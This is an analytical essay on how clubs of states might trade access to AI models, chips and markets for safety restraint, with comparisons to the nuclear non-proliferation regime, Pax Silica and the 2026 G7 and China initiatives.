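Suppose a country earns 6% of its income by running call centres for foreign companies. If AI takes over half of that work and the displaced staff find other jobs at two thirds of the pay, national income falls by 1%. Cheaper imports might offset that loss for the country as a whole, but not for the people who lost their jobs.

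Low-wage manufacturers face a slower version of the same problem, since AI favours production that uses a lot of capital and data. In the WTO's scenario without catch-up, AI raises low-income countries' exports by 24% and high-income countries' exports by about 36%. Poorer countries would export more than they would without AI, but their share of world trade would be smaller.

These losses give a state a reason to join the club only if access to the club's models would prevent some of them, as it might in customer support. The WTO cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which support staff with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and less experienced staff improved the most. Call centres without such a tool would be competing with faster rivals. A country that relies on selling office services may therefore lose more from exclusion than its own use of AI suggests,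 unless an open-weight model does the job well enough.

### What the state keeps without the tools

In an invented example, a non-member would gain 4% of its income from using AI itself and 2% from cheaper AI-made imports. If the club denies it all models and chips, and none get through, the non-member still gains the 2% from imports. That is a third of the total benefit, so leakage through trade alone is 0.33.

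Open-weight models raise this figure considerably. If they are four months behind and AI's value doubles every year, they provide 79% of the value of the newest models. The state then gains about 3.2% of its income from using AI and 2% from imports, which together make up 86% of the full benefit, and the club withholds only about 0.8%. If the state also has chips for only half the AI use it wants, it gains about 1.6% from using AI, and the club withholds 2.4%. If joining cost the state 1.5% of its income, the club would need the chip controls to persuade it to join.

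To take away the other 2%, members would have to stop selling the state ordinary goods or charge it more than other customers. Each exporter would lose sales, and the state could buy the same goods through a neighbour. Governments have imposed embargoes this broad, but usually on countries they regard as enemies, and most states a club hopes to attract are friendly.

### Refusing to buy from states outside the club

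In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a trade penalty that doesn't depend on withholding AI. An International AI Organization would certify states, rather than companies, as meeting shared safety standards for civilian AI. A certified state might have to license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and the training of models above about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting chips and other inputs to those states.

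The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The task force judges whole countries and puts those with weak controls on a grey or black list. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can easily measure how much money laundering this has prevented.

They also propose a way to discourage members from trading with a holdout and leaving the exclusion to the others. A state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Member governments would then enforce the rules by default and would need to act together to stop. But fewer states may be willing to found such an organisation, and the departure of one large market could lead others to leave or weaken the rule.

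The organisation could inspect companies on behalf of smaller states' governments, which would reduce the cost of joining. This would suit a middle-income state that has a few data centres but no regulator able to check them.

An export ban hurts a state that wants to use AI, while an import ban hurts a state that wants to sell. The import ban therefore adds to P, the penalty for staying out in the participation condition. Export bans weaken as open models and better algorithms spread. Such leakage doesn't weaken an import ban and may strengthen it, because an outsider whose exporters depend on free models from uncertified states would have more of its sales at risk.

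The two bans also have different supporters inside the club. Chip makers and AI companies lose sales under an export ban and press their governments to end it. An import ban deprives members' consumers of cheap goods but protects their manufacturers from competition, and manufacturers usually lobby harder than consumers. An import ban might therefore last longer, but those manufacturers would also have a reason to oppose certifying new members.

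### Whether anyone could trace AI in goods

Trager and colleagues describe the ban in two ways. In their summary, it covers any goods with uncertified AI in their supply chains, but their section on enforcement refers to "relevant AI products", a much shorter list. Whether customs officers could apply the ban depends on which version is used.

| What members refuse to buy | How officials could tell | States most affected | Cost to members |
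|---|---|---|---|
| AI services from uncertified states | Sellers' locations and payment records | Those with AI companies | Small while members have services as good |
| Products with a model inside, such as cars and phones | Software checks and makers' declarations | Those that make electronics and vehicles | Moderate |
| Anything made with AI's help | Suppliers' declarations, which officials could rarely check | Nearly all exporters | Large if a major manufacturer is outside |

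Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, repeat a common argument for controlling compute, that it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". AI's contribution to a shirt has none of these properties, because nothing in the shirt shows that a model scheduled the looms, and a factory without AI could have made an identical one.

Certifying whole states avoids some of this difficulty. If every supplier is in a certified state and uses only that state's models, nobody needs to examine the shirt. But a factory in a certified state could download an open-weight model from an uncertified state and run it on its own computers. Importers could require suppliers to declare which models they use, and auditors could check contracts and invoices, much as timber certifiers trace wood from the forest to the shop. These checks could miss a free download, which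 produces no invoice.

Read literally, the broad rule would also cover almost everything. The WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce surveyed 158 businesses in 2025, and three quarters of those that used AI used it for customs work. A crate of coffee might then count as embodying AI because AI helped prepare its shipping forms. The club would need to set a minimum level of AI involvement, and exporters would arrange their work to stay just below it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and expect the rules to need further development.

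The narrow version, a ban on AI services, is workable now but would deter few governments. Most states have no AI company with foreign customers. China has several, but Z.ai, a leading developer there, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, so even for it the ban would have been a small penalty. A ban on everything Chinese factories make with AI would be an enormous penalty, so China would almost certainly retaliate, which Nordhaus assumed outsiders would not do.

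### The ban under trade law

Trager and colleagues think the ban could comply with WTO rules, which let a government restrict trade to protect life or health as long as it isn't discriminating arbitrarily or protecting its own industry in disguise. To decide whether a ban qualifies, WTO judges weigh the importance of its aim, how far it serves that aim, how much trade it stops, and whether a milder measure would work. A separate exception lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests.

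The broad ban would have trouble passing this test. The exceptions usually apply to the product, and only arguably to how it was made. A chair designed by a reckless state's AI is as safe as any other chair, so members would have to argue that buying it helps pay for dangerous AI. An outsider could reply that refusing its AI services would be a milder way to achieve the same end.

Trager and colleagues cite an internet gambling case for the test. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the United States could restrict foreign betting sites to protect public morals. They still ruled against the United States because it had not shown that it applied the same restrictions to American sites that took bets on horse races. A club would similarly have to hold its own companies to the standards it demanded from outsiders, including companies in any member state that had lobbied for an exemption.

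Governments would probably find the security exception more convenient because it leaves more to their own judgment. Outsiders could also use it to justify retaliation.

### What the ban would cost members

Suppose the non-member in the earlier example sells goods worth 15% of its income to club members. If the ban covers all of them, and the workers and machines that made them earn a fifth less in other uses, the state loses 3% of its income, more than the club could withhold by denying it models and chips. If the ban covers only the AI services it sells to members, worth 0.5% of its income, it loses 0.1%.

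Members would have to buy from other suppliers. If the next-cheapest suppliers charge 5% more, the broad ban costs members the equivalent of 0.75% of the non-member's income. If the members' combined income is 50 times as large, that is a barely noticeable 0.015% of their own. If the non-member's economy is instead a third the size of the club's, the same calculation gives 0.25%, but the true cost would be higher because other suppliers could not quickly replace so large a producer.

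Checking suppliers would add to the cost. Every importer would need to know which AI models its suppliers and their suppliers use, even in states that have done nothing wrong. A large retailer could manage this, but a small one might stop buying from countries with complicated supply chains, many of them poor.

### Countries that can use little AI

Dennis and colleagues expected the threat of exclusion to be weakest against countries with few computers and poor internet access. The WTO's survey found that fewer than a third of firms in low-income and lower middle-income countries used AI, against two thirds in high-income countries. These figures are rough because only 158 firms answered, and firms that answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than most. But the gap matches wider data on internet use and speed, which closely follow income.

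Even free models need electricity and hardware to run. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that including its share of the server and cooling. The 23,000 chips that could support a million workers with AI agents would need about 32 megawatts day and night. In a country whose grid supplies 400 megawatts, that would take 8% of the power from homes and factories that may already face cuts. The country could rent computing abroad instead, but its workers would still need reliable connections. Some governments also make equipment expensive through tariffs. According to the WTO, the agreed maximum tariffs on AI-related goods reach 45% in some low-income countries.

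Skills affect how much a user gets from each answer. The WTO describes an experiment in which GPT-4 helped management consultants do simple tasks better and faster but made them worse at complex tasks beyond the model's abilities. Users therefore need to recognise which tasks the model can handle. Science and engineering graduates make up about the same share of students in low-income countries as in rich ones, but far fewer people in low-income countries go to university.

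Developers also need local data to adapt a model. A health ministry that keeps its records on paper can't train a free model on them, and a bank can't use AI to judge borrowers whose payments nobody has recorded.

Suppose that these shortages reduce a state's gain from using AI from 4% of its income to 1%. Denying it every model and chip would then cost it 1% of its income. If open models provide 79% of the value, denying it only the newest models would cost it about 0.2%. Even a modest inspection programme might cost more than that. A ban on imports made with AI would be little more effective, since a state that uses hardly any AI has few such exports. The ban might also discourage its firms from using the free models that could help them most.

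The threat of exclusion would grow as the country became able to use more AI, but a finance minister deciding this year is unlikely to give much weight to what it might cost in 2040.

A club could offer these states power stations, broadband and training, which they need more. In the WTO's simulations, better infrastructure and wider use of AI raise low-income countries' gains from 7.6% to 15.3% of income. For a country with an income of $50 billion, the difference is nearly $4 billion a year by 2040, though some of it comes from the changed assumption about which workers benefit. This help is as easy to withhold as cash, but it is expensive, and a state that left would keep the cables and the trained engineers. The club could spread its payments over many years, so that a state that quit would lose the remaining money.

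## What states have accepted in exchange for access

Governments have traded technology for restraint before. Most states gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in return for a promise of help with nuclear energy. O'Keefe named Chips for Peace after the first version of that exchange, and Belfield modelled his proposed agency on a later one. No comparable bargain exists for AI, but in 2026 governments began signing agreements about access to it, and these give some idea of what states will accept in exchange.

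### From Atoms for Peace to the suppliers' group

The United States first tried to keep nuclear technology secret. A 1946 law stopped it from sharing the technology even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the first bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and Britain did so in 1952. In December 1953, in a UN General Assembly speech that became known as Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would supply other countries for medicine, farming and electricity. A 1954 law allowed American exports to countries that promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear technology and inspect its use.

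The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made the exchange general. Five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to build nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to exchange equipment, materials and information as fully as possible.

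However, the treaty reserved few benefits for its members. Suppliers could also sell to states that had not signed, as long as inspectors could monitor the item sold, and the buyer could run its other plants without inspection. These rules allowed much of the benefit to reach non-members.

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1950s and 1960s it had received a research reactor from Canada and heavy water for it from the United States, on the understanding that it would use them peacefully. In May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the explosion peaceful. The main suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year, published shared export rules in 1978, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group began refusing new reactors and fuel to states that did not open all their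 nuclear plants to inspection only in 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect. The rule exempted the five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers.

### Whether civil nuclear help encouraged weapons programmes

The bargain rests on the assumption that a state with help for peaceful uses will be less likely to build a weapon. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this with case studies of India and Pakistan and a new data set of more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds, and Fuhrmann concluded that every kind of nuclear help carries this risk.

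This kind of study has trouble separating the effect of help from the reasons for giving it. In related work on the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers mostly helped their allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A state with a dangerous neighbour might therefore receive more help and also want a bomb more, even if the help didn't make it want one. Fuhrmann took threats into account, but no data set records every threat a government perceives. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so any estimate of what leads to a finished bomb rests on few cases.

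In 2010 the journal published replies by Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues under the title *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig had argued in other work that the danger comes from a narrower class of help, such as plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and that ordinary civil assistance matters much less. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied the technical help that the IAEA gives its members. It found that states were more likely to pursue weapons if they received help related to the fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium into fuel and deal with it after use. The IAEA's help may therefore have weakened the bargain that the agency is charged with policing.

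Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes the general conclusion. He accepts that an energy programme gives a state more of the skills it would need to build a weapon. But the programme also attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence services, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect, and it makes sanctions more damaging because the state now depends on foreign fuel and parts. He argues that these political effects offset much of the technical one. He disagrees directly with Fuhrmann, who counts power reactors among the forms of help that raise the risk.

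South Korea's experience supports Miller. In the mid-1970s its government was secretly working towards a nuclear weapon and had arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. The United States threatened to hold up financing for a power reactor and warned that the two countries' wider relationship was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. The alliance, which protected it from the North, probably mattered more to South Korea than the reactor, so the case is weaker evidence of what access alone can achieve.

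An AI club would face the same disagreement over which benefits to offer. Fuhrmann's findings count against sharing know-how, while Miller's argument favours benefits that leave a member dependent, such as rented compute.

Suppliers have not always used nuclear help to obtain restraint, either. The Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance* lists American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979, Soviet help to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq. The suppliers hoped for influence, better relations and, in some cases, favourable access to oil. A government that can offer oil has less need to accept restraint in exchange for help.

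### India's exemption

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 rule, which would have required inspections at all of India's nuclear facilities. India still hadn't signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it had tested more weapons in 1998. It agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and repeated its promise not to test again. It kept its weapons, and the other eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors.

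Exclusion from nuclear trade had hurt India, which has little good-quality uranium. By 2008 many of its reactors were running at around half capacity because they were short of fuel. But the exclusion had not persuaded India to disarm, and by the 2000s the suppliers had their own reasons to end it. American, French and Russian companies wanted to sell reactors, and the Bush administration wanted India as a counterweight to China. Russia had already sold India reactor fuel in 2001 over the objections of nearly every other member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

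The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any one of its 45 members could have blocked India's exemption in 2008. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, but all gave way under American pressure. France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India within four weeks of the exemption.

Pakistan asked for treatment similar to India's and did not get it. China sold it more reactors anyway, arguing that a contract signed before China joined the group covered them. India got round the rule because suppliers wanted its business, whereas Pakistan relied on its friendship with China.

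A state considering an AI club's offer could conclude from the exemption that a large country may lose less by refusing than it seems. If the state expects the club to relent after ten years, it will weigh ten years of exclusion, not a permanent loss. A small state can't expect the same leniency. The exemption was also awkward for countries such as Brazil and South Africa, which had joined the treaty on its full terms in the 1990s.

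### Nuclear fuel and AI models

Nuclear suppliers could keep a gate half closed for decades because most of what they controlled was heavy, scarce and easy to count.

| | Nuclear material | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Every kilogram takes more mining and processing | Anyone who holds the file can copy it |
| Amount that matters | 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, by the IAEA's measure | About 1,400 gigabytes for Kimi K3, which fits on a portable drive |
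| Peaceful and dangerous versions | Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, most bombs about 90% | Often one model, with filters |
| Repeat supply | Most power reactors need new fuel every year or two | A downloaded model keeps working |
| Time for a rival to catch up | Four years from the first American bomb to the first Soviet one | About four months for open-weight models in early 2026 |

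Nuclear knowledge did leak in the 1970s, when A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but the buyers still had to build thousands of precise machines and find uranium to enrich. The designs are roughly comparable to a model's weights, and the centrifuges and uranium to chips.

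The similarity between uranium and chips has limits. Chips are better to withhold in that fewer countries can make the advanced ones and old stock loses its value. But they are much worse in that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls at least threefold a year on the lowest estimate, while the uranium needed for a bomb has stayed roughly constant for decades. If uranium behaved like compute, the 25 kilograms needed today would shrink to less than one in three years, and inspectors would soon have to find much smaller amounts.

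The enrichment figures also explain why the nuclear bargain could offer states a useful reward without giving them bomb material. A supplier can sell reactor fuel to a hospital or power company knowing that it will not explode. An AI club would like to offer an equivalent model that translates documents and helps doctors but can't write cyberattacks. Developers try to approximate this with filters, but Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's filters within days of its release.

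### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that cooperate on the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It began in December 2025. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology. By June 2026, according to Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, it had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. (The exact count varies, because some participants have not signed the declaration.)

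On 15 November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. An earlier Atlantic Council analysis of the group, *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, describes what most of the ten bring to it.

| Signers | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| United States | Frontier models and chip design |
| Japan, South Korea | Chip manufacturing |
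| Australia | Critical minerals |
| Israel, United Kingdom | Specialised chip design |
| India | Engineers and growing mineral processing |
| Singapore | Connections across Asia and a base for American technology companies |
| Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Energy and state investment funds |

All ten accept the same mild undertakings. They agree that sensitive technologies and the infrastructure behind AI supply chains, such as ports, data networks and power, need protection, and they affirm that protecting them is a shared task. They also reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their own rules and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five groups, on subjects such as supply chain cooperation and security. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that the participants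 discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

The declaration sets no limit on AI development. One of the proposed groups would work on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The signers describe the danger of theft, illicit transfer or misuse by hostile actors, but do not mention models that are unsafe in their owners' hands. They recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but promise no particular model or quantity of chips, and the declaration has no provision for expelling a signer that breaks its commitments.

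Members receive some benefits that the United States could withhold. Pax Silica offers a "concierge" service to help governments buy American AI products, and CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* mentions shared investment opportunities. ANI's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods* reports that Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of the group, announced Pax Pass at the June summit. The scheme, with $50 million of American funding, would speed members' cargoes through Panama. Helberg also announced a training programme with Stanford University. Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results by then and warned that it would suffer if partners saw no clear benefits.

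In the terms of the participation condition, Pax Silica offers a small V at a very small c. Such an offer can attract two dozen states, but their membership doesn't show how many would accept an inspector. Members have contributed money, minerals and political alignment, and at least three have committed money through their sovereign wealth funds. Nobody has asked them to accept restraint, so their signatures are not evidence that they would refuse it. If anything, the group has promoted the opposite. At the same summit, 35 governments and regions signed a statement on AI opportunity, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Helberg as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

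Some Pax Silica members clearly care about access. The Atlantic Council notes that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates objected when the AI Diffusion Rule placed them in its second tier, which they believed would keep them at least a generation behind. Pax Silica admitted them in return for what they could contribute. An American-led restraint club would have to ask these governments to accept inspections in exchange for roughly the access they now get for investment and cooperation.

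The clearest attempt to attach a condition to access is a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories, which Reuters obtained in August 2026. It warns them that they cannot belong both to Pax Silica and to initiatives with conflicting expectations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, points out that the letter never names China. Reuters could not establish when or in what form Washington would send it. The letter's condition is loyalty, and a state could meet it while building any model it liked.

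### Access talks at the G7

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France on 15 June, three days after the United States ordered that foreign users be barred from Anthropic's newest models. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that delegates raised the idea of an exemption with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at the opening dinner. The exemption would restore access for a limited number of trusted partners, either countries or companies.

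The other governments argued mainly from their position as customers. President Macron said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe's use of the best models was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who attended as a guest, shared Macron's worry about a sudden cut-off.

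The summit ended without a deal on access, and Washington turned down a request for a bilateral exemption, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs. Within two weeks the United States had lifted the order, so partners no longer needed an exemption.

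None of these accounts mentions a government offering to limit its own AI development in return for access, or an American official asking for it. The order had lasted days, and the leaders had good reason to expect that commercial pressure would end it. An exclusion that looked permanent might have produced a different offer. The talks suggest that allies will see a cut-off as a breach of trust before they see it as the start of a negotiation, so a club that includes allies would need to announce its conditions well before enforcing them.

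### China's offer

On the last day of the summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join a global AI cooperation organisation that Beijing was setting up. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this invitation, and China's cheap or free models, with the G7's debate about who should get access to American ones. Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July. It is based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*.

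Governments can use China's free models without joining the organisation, so the models aren't a reward for membership. The organisation may still offer members training or infrastructure, and it gives developing countries a seat in a body where the United States does not set the agenda.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both sides' groups by August. It has large reserves of minerals that chip makers need, and its government expected investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure from Pax Silica. Joining both had few drawbacks until Washington began to object. If Kazakhstan had to choose, it would give up the less valuable membership, so the American threat carries weight only to the extent that Kazakhstan couldn't get Pax Silica's benefits elsewhere.

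Despite its invitation, China is weighing restrictions on overseas access to some of its leading models for reasons of national security, according to CNA. If it imposed them, the free supply of models that undermines an American-led club would shrink without any agreement between China and the United States.

Chinese officials object to exclusive groups in principle. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman, who responded to the San Francisco Declaration by saying that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposes closed groupings. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that many middle powers were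 not choosing sides in the debate over AI rules but "joining everything". The newspaper has an obvious interest in this finding, but the conduct of Kazakhstan and India fits it. India signed the San Francisco Declaration a few months after warning the G7 about an American cut-off.

### Buyers who set the conditions

States without frontier models have asked directly for control. In September 2026, for example, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing and a UN-linked institution. Neither the United States nor China signed, so the signatories had little access of their own to withhold.

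LaForge and Orr's proposal lets such countries bargain with access to their combined markets. The party that faces exclusion is then a company, or the government behind it. Market access is fairly easy to withhold because banks, hospitals and ministries buy through contracts, which a regulator can forbid even if some individuals still reach a banned service through an intermediary.

How much a coalition can demand of a developer depends on how much it buys. In an invented example, a developer earns $60 billion a year, $9 billion of it in the coalition's countries. It would accept independent tests before each release if they cost it $1 billion a year, including the cost of delay. But it would leave those markets rather than stop training stronger models if stopping cost it $20 billion a year in sales elsewhere. On these figures, the coalition could obtain tests, reports and perhaps inspections,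 but not a halt to training.

The coalition would also have less influence over a company that gives its models away, because that company has few sales to lose. Governments of countries that sell technology may push back too. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American companies. India and Japan, two of the countries LaForge and Orr name, have signed the San Francisco Declaration, so they would be setting conditions on American models while cooperating with Washington on "pro-innovation" rules.

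A market coalition has one advantage over a club of suppliers in that open-weight models can work in its favour. If a good free model had passed its tests, the coalition would lose little by refusing an untested American one.

### Whether two suppliers could agree

A second supplier limits how much restraint the first can demand. In the earlier invented example, a state that joins the club gains 100 from its benefits, loses 30 from restraint, and gains 2 in safety. If a rival offers AI worth 80 and asks for nothing, the state gets 72 from the club and 80 from the rival, so it refuses the club. To win the state back, the club would have to soften its terms until the state lost no more than 22 from restraint. If the rival's offer improved to 90, that limit would fall to 12. If the rival matched the club's 100, the limit would fall to 2. The state's own restraint is worth that much to it in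 safety, so the club would get nothing in return for its AI.

The suppliers could instead agree to set the same terms. If both demanded restraint that costs 30, a state that refused one could not go to the other, and it would join as long as less than 72% of the benefits leaked by other routes. But either supplier could then soften its terms a little and win customers and allies from the other. If both did so, they would split the world much as before but with less restraint.

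The nuclear suppliers resisted this temptation better than one might expect. In the middle of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then on export rules. Each feared that weapons might spread to the other's allies, and there were few enough suppliers for each to notice what the others sold. The terms also did not limit either country's own arsenal, which made them much easier to accept than an agreement to disarm would have been.

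An AI agreement on the same lines would let the United States and China keep their frontier models while everyone else gave up building rivals. That might appeal to both governments, but it would do little about the danger MIRI's researchers fear most, since the companies closest to superintelligence are in those two countries. To address that danger, the two suppliers would also have to restrain themselves, while each suspected the other of continuing in secret.

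In their 2026 talks, the United States and China had not got as far as the terms on which they supply other countries. Before a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would work out ways to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods for testing advanced systems. In September he and the Chinese vice premier had discussed an emergency channel for serious incidents, but according to VOA it was not yet operating. Shared testing methods would still be a start, because two suppliers can't demand the same standard from their customers until they agree on how to measure it.

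### Risks that a partial coalition leaves open

Some critics object to any selective club, even one that keeps its members, because a dangerous system built outside it would endanger everyone. This is partly why China argues for a body open to every country, and why the leaders call for an institution linked to the UN.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had mixed success. It has about 190 members. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, using plutonium from a reactor it had run while it was a member. Its leaders valued the weapon more than keeping access and avoiding sanctions. Yet the treaty has been useful, because each extra nuclear state adds to the danger without making the other states' restraint pointless. If a single uncontrolled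 superintelligence could kill everyone, one state acting as North Korea did would be enough to defeat an AI treaty.

Defenders of a smaller coalition can reply that it needs only the states able to build such a system, but that list grows as training gets cheaper. In 2026 few countries had both the chips and the engineers, and one treaty between the United States and China would cover most of them. A state the club does not need this year may need an invitation in five years, when the club's older models and chips are worth less to it.

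A body that admits every state on easy terms still needs a benefit it can withhold. It has no outsiders to pressure, so it must rely on the threat of expulsion to make members follow its rules. It is not yet clear what a member of China's organisation or the proposed UN institution would lose by ignoring the rules.
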